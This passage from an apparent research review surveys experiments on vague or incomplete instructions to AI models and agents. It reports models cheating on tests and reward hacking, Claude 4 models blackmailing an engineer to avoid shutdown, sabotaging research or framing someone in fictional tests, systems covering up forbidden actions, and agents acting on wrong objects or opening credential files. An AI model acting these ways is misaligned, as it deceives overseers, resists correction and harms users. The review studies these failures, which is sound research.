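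The researchers also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not change the tests preserved their performance and blocked the most common method of cheating, though not the others. *Every Model Cheats* describes another benchmark in which securing the test environment reduced exploits by 87.7%. These measures work even if a model ignores its instructions, but someone has to foresee which parts of the environment it might exploit.

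Newer models respond more strongly to instructions, though very unevenly. *CheatBench* (2026) measures cheating in ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and software engineering. Its normal instructions do not mention honesty, and the researchers then added one of two short reminders.

| Model | Honesty unstated | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |
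| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |

Telling GPT-6 Astra not to cheat removed 94% of its cheating, so most of that cheating came from a missing requirement. Whoever wrote the original task presumably thought honesty too obvious to mention. The same two-word instruction removed only 21% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating.

After the reminder to do its own work, Claude Fable 5.1 did not cheat on writing tasks but still cheated on 45% of the mathematics tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games, with instructions that ranged from the bare rules to an explicit ban on hacking. It describes the instructions as less effective than expected. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports that METR also encountered the problem in 2026, when an Anthropic agent used workarounds after a programmer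 had told it not to.

The differences between models suggest that training largely determines how much a clear instruction helps. Wording that worked on one model, or on small tasks, may not work elsewhere, so a team needs to test it on the model and the kind of task it will use.

### Telling a model what training rewards

Instructions can also matter earlier, during training. Suppose a company rewards a model for code that passes a few tests, and some of that code passes by using a shortcut. If the instructions required a proper solution, the company has rewarded the model for disobeying them, but if they allowed the shortcut, the same reward teaches the model to follow instructions.

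Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in its real coding environments also began to misbehave in other ways, a result that *Truthgate* (2026) cites. When the training instructions presented the hacking as acceptable, the models developed 75–90% less of this wider misbehaviour, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026).

The method is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it on small models in four settings. In one, the researchers trained a model only on code that was rigged to pass a visible test and would fail others. Training with ordinary instructions taught the model to write rigged code. When the researchers added an instruction asking for such code during training and removed it afterwards, the model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than with ordinary instructions. With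 two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although the training data contained no correct solutions.

In another experiment, which resembles the GPT-4o case, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems. In each example, the user suggested the correct answer, and the model praised the user, agreed and worked through the solution. Afterwards the model also agreed with users who were wrong. The researchers tried seven warnings at the time of use that the user might be mistaken, and the best of them reduced the sycophancy only slightly. Stating during training that the user was correct usually worked better, though it slightly reduced accuracy on that kind of problem.

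This supports giving instructions early, but in an unusual sense, because the researchers asked for the behaviour they were trying to prevent instead of describing more clearly what they wanted. The method worked because the request matched the behaviour in the training examples. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that when an instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

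Trainers have to know what is wrong with their training signal to use the method. A company that had not noticed that thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery would not have known what instruction to write. The exact wording also matters. In an experiment on restaurant reviews, instructions that named the misleading pattern precisely worked better than vague ones. In the arithmetic experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made it far less effective.

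The models may also keep the bad behaviour and associate it with the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly every time when the training instruction was present, and almost never after it was removed. This was the intended result, but it doesn't show what the models would do if a user later wrote something similar to the instruction.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

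Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, *Claude's Constitution*, is the company's final authority on how Claude should behave, but it warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated one such failure. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

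Nobody needed to clarify that blackmail was wrong. In one response, the model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could be considered blackmail, but that its main goal was more important. Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in the safety training were mostly to blame. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model act as an agent, carrying out a task with tools.

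They first trained the model on about 10,000 invented dilemmas similar to the tests, using only responses in which it did nothing wrong. They then made new responses that also discussed the model's ethics and values. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across the three kinds of test.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
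| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | about as low, with 1/28 of the data |

The second and third rows contain the same kind of situation and the same correct choice, so the model evidently learned more from responses that explained the choice. The last row is more surprising, because in those examples a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. As part of preparing that data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

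An acceptance test can also mislead if developers have trained the model on cases like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Training on the smaller set of advice examples led to better results on a broader audit than training on either set of test-like dilemmas.

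Even Anthropic's improved methods have not solved this problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more of its effort into catching misbehaviour that does not appear in the models' written reasoning and tracing its causes. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

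The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models. These results are compatible with Lindsey's more pessimistic view, because all ten faults had names and public tests before the work began, whereas much of the behaviour that worries developers turns up in situations they have not thought to test.

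Kutasov and colleagues say that, as well as teaching reasons, developers need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution. They do not claim that teaching reasons would stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training rewards hacking. A clear rule helps because developers can compare the rewards with it. OpenAI could have made this comparison before it used the thumbs signal in training, by collecting answers that users had liked but its main signal had rated poorly, and having people check them for flattery. If many were flattering, OpenAI would have known that the new signal conflicted with its rule before any user saw the update.

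## Experiments that remove information from an AI agent's instructions

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often cheated on coding tasks even though researchers had told them exactly what to do. In other experiments, researchers take a task with complete instructions and an automatic check of the result, then make part of the instructions ambiguous or delete it. They keep the task and the check the same.

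One version of the instructions for the broadband company's assistant could say that a customer with a dead line must be able to reach a person, and another could omit this. If the assistant leaves many more of these customers unable to reach a person under the second version, the omission caused the difference. Hindsight and confounding are much less of a problem here than in comparisons of real projects. But the researchers have to decide how much to remove and how to score an agent that makes a reasonable guess, and both decisions affect the results a great deal.

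### Forty-eight tasks in seven versions

AM-Bench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, consists of 48 practical tasks such as scheduling a meeting, summarising sales or setting permissions for a folder. Each task has one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. In the full version of one task, the agent has to report the number of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, it has to give "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version without a goal, it receives only the file's location and the restrictions on what it may open.

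Huang and colleagues tested five recent models with each of four harnesses, which are programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its commands. They made three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all of its original constraints.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
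|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An ambiguous goal raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 75% and lowered average success on all 48 tasks. It also made the agents less consistent. With full instructions, the same agent succeeded at least once in three attempts 85% of the time, and in all three 67% of the time. With an ambiguous goal, these figures fell to 40% and 11%, so many of the successes were probably lucky guesses.

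The threefold increase depends on how much information the researchers removed, so it does not measure how much vague goals matter in general. A new employee who was told only where a file was would not know what to do with it either. The sensible response would be to ask, but nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task.

A model's performance with clear instructions was also a poor predictor of its performance with unclear ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest average success rates across the other six versions.

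### Scoring agents on rules they never saw

Agents finished the task slightly more often when a constraint was missing than when they had full instructions, but none of the runs with a missing constraint counted as a success. This is partly because Huang and colleagues judged every version by the original constraints, so an agent could fail for breaking a rule it had not been given.

Some missing-constraint versions do more than leave the rule out. One task is to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full instructions forbid opening certain protected files, and the tool that opens one of them carries a warning that the file contains credentials and is not needed. The missing-constraint version removes the ban and the warning and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the file is doing what the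 instructions suggest. Huang and colleagues' guidelines for writing the versions allowed this kind of encouragement in other tasks too.

The 0% therefore does not show that agents are careless. In a real company, though, the credentials would be just as exposed, and managers might not notice because the invitation would look fine. If the runs had been checked only for whether the agent finished its work, these would have scored as high as the fully instructed ones.

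The ambiguous constraint is a somewhat fairer test. In the meeting task, this version forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but describes the protected file as something used to complete the submission, so some agents had reason to think the file was allowed. Across all the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke the original constraints in 53% of runs.

### How much could answers have recovered?

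The last column of the table is an estimate. For each run in which an agent asked for information or permission, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with the average of the same agent's three runs on the fully specified task. If the agent had succeeded in two of those three runs, the run with the question counted as two thirds of a success. Runs without a question kept their original results.

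This is generous to the agents that asked, because it assumes they would get all the missing information and do as well as if they had had it from the start. It also ignores any rules they broke before asking. Even so, no version's success rate exceeds 37%, less than half the rate with full instructions. Most of the loss remains because the agents often did not ask.

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing. Estimated success with answers is higher for a missing goal than for an ambiguous one, although the observed success rate was only half as high. Agents with no goal were more likely to notice that they needed one, while those with an ambiguous goal could pick a meaning and carry on. In line with this, the researchers who studied the cancelled Dutch project suspected that a document that looks poor prompts more questions than one that looks adequate.

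Missing constraints are the hardest to recover because an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it was never given. The small gain in the estimates implies that agents asked a question in at most about one in ten of these runs. A user who wants to keep an agent away from certain files therefore has to say so at the start or block access to them.

### Acting on the wrong object

In AM-Bench, an agent that stops to ask scores no higher than one that guesses wrong. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, distinguish asking from guessing wrong in a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It covers 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project or undoing a release. Each job has 32 versions of the instructions, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its object, and whether a mistake would affect a small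 test system or one that many people share. A program then checks whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the job required.

The best-known result is that agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all runs, but the introduction restricts it to runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results confirm that the introduction is right:

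| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Violations, as a share of those runs | Violations, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 55.8% | 46.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 56.0% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 58.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 55.8% | 27.0% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 67.8% | 32.6% |

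The correct range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. The difference matters when comparing agents. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code were equally likely to cross a boundary once they acted, but DeepSeek-v4 acted far more often, so it crossed boundaries much more often overall.

These averages include fairly clear instructions, so the effect of vagueness shows up only when the versions are compared. When the instructions named the object exactly, agents acted on the wrong one in about 7% of all runs. With the least precise descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects were old, the rate was about 45%. The share of runs in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more fell from about 48% to 5%.

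Agents became only slightly more cautious when given less information, acting in 71% of runs with the exact name and 60% with the least precise description. They acted at almost the same rate whether a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0%) or a contained one (65.5%). Unclear wording about the action did less harm than unclear wording about the object, because agents could often work out the action once they knew the object.

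UnderSpecBench is a fairer test than AM-Bench's test of missing constraints because an agent that could not tell which object the user meant could ask or stop without committing a violation. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question in 44.5% of its runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in only 1.7%.

How often agents overstepped when instructions had a gap also depended on what they could reach. When a job involved a single object, such as a branch or a file, agents did more than they should in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of job. For jobs that ran through shared systems, such as those that direct web traffic, the figures were 60% and 77%. No human approved each step in the experiment, although many companies would require this, and none of the models is among the strongest now available. Ji and colleagues also allow only one correct action per job, so they may have marked some defensible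 choices as violations.

### One requirement, two correct programs

A defensible choice can also fail in ordinary programming tasks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, took 1,304 short tasks from existing benchmarks and had an AI model write four ambiguous versions of each. They call the result Orchid. One of its requirements is to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of whole numbers while keeping the remaining ones in order. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, this has two reasonable readings:

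| Reading | In the programming language Python | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every number that appears more than once | `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]` | 1, 3, 5 |
| Keep the first copy of each number | `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The tests come from the original task and accept only one of these results. A program based on the other reading fails, even though it matches the text.

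Across six models, ambiguity lowered the share of programs that passed by an average of 7.2 percentage points. GPT-4 accounts for about half of that drop. On the 1,140 tasks from one of the two source benchmarks, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points with every type of ambiguity tested, while no other model lost much more than 10. Such a large, uniform drop suggests something besides ambiguity affected GPT-4's results. The other five models lost about 4 points on average, which is small compared with the drop on AM-Bench. The drop was probably smaller because the original meaning was still one of the plausible readings, and models often chose it.

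Yang, Hu and colleagues had each model write five programs for every requirement. On one set of tasks, pairs of GPT-4's programs for the same requirement gave different test results 14% of the time when the requirement was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. Developers could use these differences as a warning that a requirement needs clarifying. But even for ambiguous requirements, 72% of the pairs gave the same results, so agreement between programs doesn't show that a requirement is clear, just as agreement between readers didn't in the Dutch study. The title of *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) makes the same point.

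Asking the models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous did not solve this. In tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 labeled nearly all of the ambiguous requirements as ambiguous, but also nearly all of the clear ones. These models came out between 2023 and January 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling the difference.

### Requirements that models meet without being asked

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt is harmless if the model would meet it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements they aren't given. They collected 60 requirements for three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for one task, and checked whether three models' answers also met the other half.

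On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt did not state it. Still, in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Models seem to have learned general habits of good writing, but they are worse at anticipating special cases.

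Developers were not very good at predicting which requirements they needed to state. Yang, Shi and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts and found that models met 65.2% of them without being asked.

Relying on a model's habits is risky because they can change. When a company updated its model, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, the model was 48% less likely to write answers that a reader could skim. A developer who had never written down that requirement would probably have no test for it, and might learn about the change from users.

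Stating everything in one prompt also caused failures, because the models had trouble following long lists of requirements. When a prompt stated only one requirement, they met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but most of those that the models met less often had no obvious conflict.

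Even in a crowded prompt, stating a requirement that the model tends to miss is probably still better than omitting it, but many other requirements can be left out. Yang, Shi and colleagues used a search program to find which requirements were worth stating to Llama 3.3. The program dropped about half of them, and the model then met 3.8 percentage points more of the full set, which included the dropped requirements. This was possible only because the researchers had already listed every requirement and written an automatic check for each, so developers who shorten a prompt this way still need to test for the requirements they leave out.

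These models are old, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. It is less clear that their behavior is more stable from one version to the next.

### Ambiguous rules for a model's behaviour

The documents that AI companies write to govern their models can also contain ambiguous or conflicting rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated over 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

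The researchers gave these requests to 12 models, five of them from OpenAI. They reasoned that if the Model Spec gives clear guidance on a request, the OpenAI models should respond similarly, so strong disagreement may indicate a gap or conflict in it. Three AI judges then compared the OpenAI models' answers with the Model Spec. The judges objected to all five answers in 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and in 5.1% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

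Some of the examples show how the rules could be at fault. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving out dangerous information. If someone asks for risky details that a researcher might legitimately need, refusing can break the first rule and answering can break the second. Stricter obedience would not resolve this conflict, but a clause stating which rule takes priority might.

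Still, the study does not establish that ambiguous or conflicting clauses lead to more violations. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the models disagreed, and then found ambiguities and conflicts by reading examples. They did not rate the clauses in advance or change any of them. Some requests may be difficult enough that models disagree and make mistakes even where the rules are clear.

The method of counting violations adds to the problem, because an answer counted against a model if most judges either thought it broke the rules or could not tell. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Unclear rules would therefore raise the count even if the models behaved well. A better test would follow AM-Bench's design and train copies of a model on versions of the document that differ in a single clause.

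### Are the gaps realistic?

The researchers in these experiments chose which details to remove, and they had reason to choose ones that mattered. *LHAW*, for example, looks for tasks on which agents make progress with full information but may fail without a critical detail. This is a good way to study how agents handle important gaps, but it provides little evidence of how often gaps in ordinary requests are important.

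*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 requests that developers had made to coding agents and found that 88% described the problem or the desired feature and little else. Only 7% of the tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks were that sparse. The researchers then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to match the real requests and rewrote them in a similar casual style.

The average success rate of seven models fell from 46.8% to 40.4% when requests were shortened. The failure rate rose by about an eighth, compared with a threefold rise for AM-Bench's ambiguous goals. One likely reason for the smaller rise is that the shortened requests still described the problem, and an agent can often work out the rest from the code. The true effect of sparse requests may be somewhat larger, because Kim and colleagues could use only tasks whose original descriptions were unusually complete,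 and what remained after shortening may have been clearer than what a hurried developer would write.

The kind of information mattered more than the amount. For bug fixes, describing the correct behavior raised success by 8 percentage points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer had no measurable benefit. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised success by up to 7 points. Only 5% of the real requests included this kind of information. Both useful additions tell the agent more about the intended use, which it may not be able to find in the code.

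Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, also chose what information to remove by studying real requests, in their case to agents that search the literature and write reports. They compared researchers' first and final questions in 203 conversations and found new information in 176 of the final questions, most often a limit such as a period or place (45%) or a technical term (37%). They then had an AI model remove the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. To check that its rewriting looked natural, they had the model do the same to the researchers' final questions, and asked GPT-4o to distinguish these rewrites from the researchers' real first questions. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, barely better than guessing.

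Removing a limit or a technical term made the agents' reports significantly less useful for the original question. The cited sources supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked only the citations would not have noticed the problem. But the 203 conversations came from just three junior researchers, and in each one the researcher had rephrased the question after seeing an answer. The sample therefore excluded vague questions that got a good answer the first time.

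Careful reviewers can also miss real gaps in instructions. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose creators had written the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the instructions left out at least one requirement, and most of the models that otherwise passed the task had skipped it. The "full" instructions in an experiment may therefore have gaps too, which would make the difference between clear and unclear versions look smaller than it is.

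None of these experiments covers a common kind of vague goal, one that the people setting it haven't yet agreed on. Each experiment started with a complete task and hid part of it, so there was always a right answer that the agent could have found by asking. At CarCorp, the business team disagreed about what made a good lead, so an agent that asked what "quality" meant would have had to wait for the company to decide.

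## Experiments on asking for clarification, early and late

The usual argument for asking early is that a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix later. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, made this case in a 1976 article and in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. On the large projects in the book, at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, the cost of a fix rose as much as 100-fold before the software was delivered, though it rose much less on small projects.

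Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind later statements of the claim and found that nearly all of them led back to Boehm. One 2004 report lists nine studies in support, but only Boehm's book uses real project data, and several of the others use made-up examples. Of the few independent sources, some show a steep rise and others almost none, and in most cases nobody can check the original data any more.

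### Minutes per defect in 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time by the minute, along with the stage at which each defect arose and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. These are the results for defects that began in the requirements:

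| Stage at which developers removed the defect | Median time | Slowest tenth took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Unit test | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The median fix time stays flat until integration test, when developers combine their code with other people's, and is then about two and a half times as high. The researchers' statistical test found no reliable difference between any of these stages, and they concluded that the data showed no sign of Boehm's effect. That conclusion is convincing for a 100-fold rise, because nothing in the data comes close to one, but less convincing for a doubling or tripling, because fix times varied widely and some stages may have had as few as 30 defects to compare.

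The study also counted very small problems as defects, including typing errors that reviewers caught, and its analysis didn't account for severity. At Bosch, the ambiguous requirements that reviewers missed took an average of 11 working hours each to fix, so the two records probably cover different kinds of problems.

The logs end at delivery, so they leave out any requirement that nobody questions until the system is in use. This omission matters more for AI systems. The health-care algorithm's cost target and Facebook's interaction score were both questioned only once the systems were in use, and correcting them late meant harm to patients and users as well as more work for programmers.

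Finally, all 171 projects used the same method, the Team Software Process. It starts by making sure that managers have clearly identified the goals for cost, schedule and scope, and it has developers review their work at every stage. The teams removed 44% of their defects before they started coding. Late fixes may have taken little effort because the teams had already dealt with the worst misunderstandings, and the study had no projects without this early work for comparison. The projects were also small, typically involving six or seven people for about two months.

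### Supplying the answer at a chosen moment

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task repeatedly and change only when the correction arrives. AM-Bench's estimate of how much agents would have recovered by getting answers assumed that they would do as well as if they had known everything from the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the answer comes later.

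One experiment ran 84 tasks from *LHAW* under three conditions: with full instructions, with incomplete instructions, and with incomplete instructions plus a message that supplied the missing information partway through. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions.

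The table shows two of the three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. Each score is the share of task-model pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Pairs | Full instructions | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
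| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

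We can compare the rows by dividing the improvement from the message by the gap between having full instructions and never getting the missing information. For goals on MCP-Atlas, a message at 10% recovered (0.78 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or 95% of the gap. At 30% it recovered 25%, at 50% it recovered 10%, and at 70% or later it recovered nothing.

One of these tasks was to export data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". The user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets open directly, but models that weren't told this produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the clarification came halfway through the task, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

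Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run. That conclusion rests on very few cases. The difference between scores of 0.78 and 0.50 is the difference between 14 and nine of the 18 pairs, which could be due to chance. The tasks are also so short that the 10% mark usually falls right after the first action. In the shortest tasks, the 10% and 30% messages arrive at the same time.

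In the coding tasks, by contrast, a message about the goal still recovered 95% of the gap when it came 70% of the way through the run. Some of those tasks took only one action, so all five messages came at the same point, which makes delay look less harmful than it is. On the third benchmark, simulated office work, information about the goal didn't help at any point, but agents rarely succeeded there even with full instructions.

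Clarification about missing inputs, such as which table holds the customer records, should be able to wait longer than clarification about goals, because an agent can find inputs itself. Gulati and colleagues report that messages about inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task. But on MCP-Atlas, such a message recovered 54% of the gap when it came 10% of the way through, and only 13% when it came 30% or 50% of the way through. Messages about goals recovered 25% and 10% at the same two later points, so the contrast between goals and inputs is weaker than Gulati and colleagues suggest.

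The MCP-Atlas results are uninformative about when to clarify constraints, because agents did no better with full instructions than with the constraint left out. On the coding tasks, a message supplying the constraint 10% of the way through recovered the whole performance gap between those two conditions. Messages sent between 30% and 70% of the way through recovered 72% of the gap, and one sent at 90% recovered 48%.

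These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that leaving any type of clarification until after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Even at 90%, agents that learned of the constraint scored 0.68, against 0.56 for those that never did, as the body of the paper acknowledges. An agent that realises late that it doesn't know a rule should therefore still ask. The best support for the abstract comes from inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 0.25 with a message at 90% and 0.33 without one, a difference of about two pairs out of 28.

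These scores measure only the finished result, so they can miss harm that delay causes along the way. If a user waits until 90% to say that the agent must not open a file of passwords, the agent may already have opened it. Agents also waste more work when messages come late. On the coding tasks, they had taken an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions before a message at 10%, and 10.4 before one at 90%.

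Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 300 runs of the office tasks. They told the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway for Claude. Gulati and colleagues call this severely late for questions about goals, but they base the ideal moment mostly on MCP-Atlas, and timing made hardly any difference on the office tasks.

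### How much asking recovers

In the timing experiment, the agent received the right information whether or not it knew that anything was missing. Normally, an agent has to notice the gap and then ask about it. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps with 419 programming tasks, each with one to three details deleted. One task asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model could ask one question or write the program. It got an answer only if its question matched one the researchers had prepared.

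All six models solved fewer tasks after asking for clarification than with the full requirements, by between 8 and 20 percentage points. GPT-5 solved 41.1% after asking and 52.5% with the full requirements. The requirements had 1.65 gaps per task on average, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, more than one per gap, but still scored 14 points lower than with the full requirements because many of its questions weren't about the gaps. When a task had two gaps, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better at asking.

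Some of this shortfall has little to do with ambiguity. Fang and colleagues present three failures in detail. In two of them, the model didn't follow a requirement that was still clear enough after the researchers deleted part of the task, so it had no need to ask a question. One task describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. After the researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty, the model wrote a program that starts with no cards. The other task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. After they deleted the worked example, the model produced a longer palindrome.

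Agents that repair software solve more problems from incomplete reports when they are required to ask questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents summaries of 500 reports of software problems, and gave the full reports to a second model that played the user. When the instructions required questions, the agents solved up to 74% more problems than with the summaries alone. Their success rates were 54% to 89% of those with the full reports, depending on the model.

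Without that requirement, the models almost never asked questions. When the researchers only encouraged questions, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly distinguished summaries from full reports 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, no matter how strongly they encouraged it to.

Percentages of full performance can make asking look more effective than it is, because an agent that asks nothing already solves some problems. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) report enough detail to separate the effect of asking from what the agent solves without it. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions before work starts, and had the same coding agent use the answers to fix 250 problems.

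| Who asked the questions | Questions per problem | Problems solved | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

The paper reports that CLARITI recovers 88% of full performance (36.8 divided by 41.6). Asking nothing already recovers 54% by that measure, so the last column's figure of three quarters is fairer, and it is still a large recovery from three questions. CLARITI solves only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage is asking 41% fewer questions.

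### Which questions are worth asking

CLARITI's training rewarded questions that the user could answer and that concerned information the agent needed. Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of the problems, barely more than with no questions. Without the reward for asking about needed information, it solved 32.0%. The researchers suspect that unanswerable questions harm performance by filling the agent's instructions with useless material.

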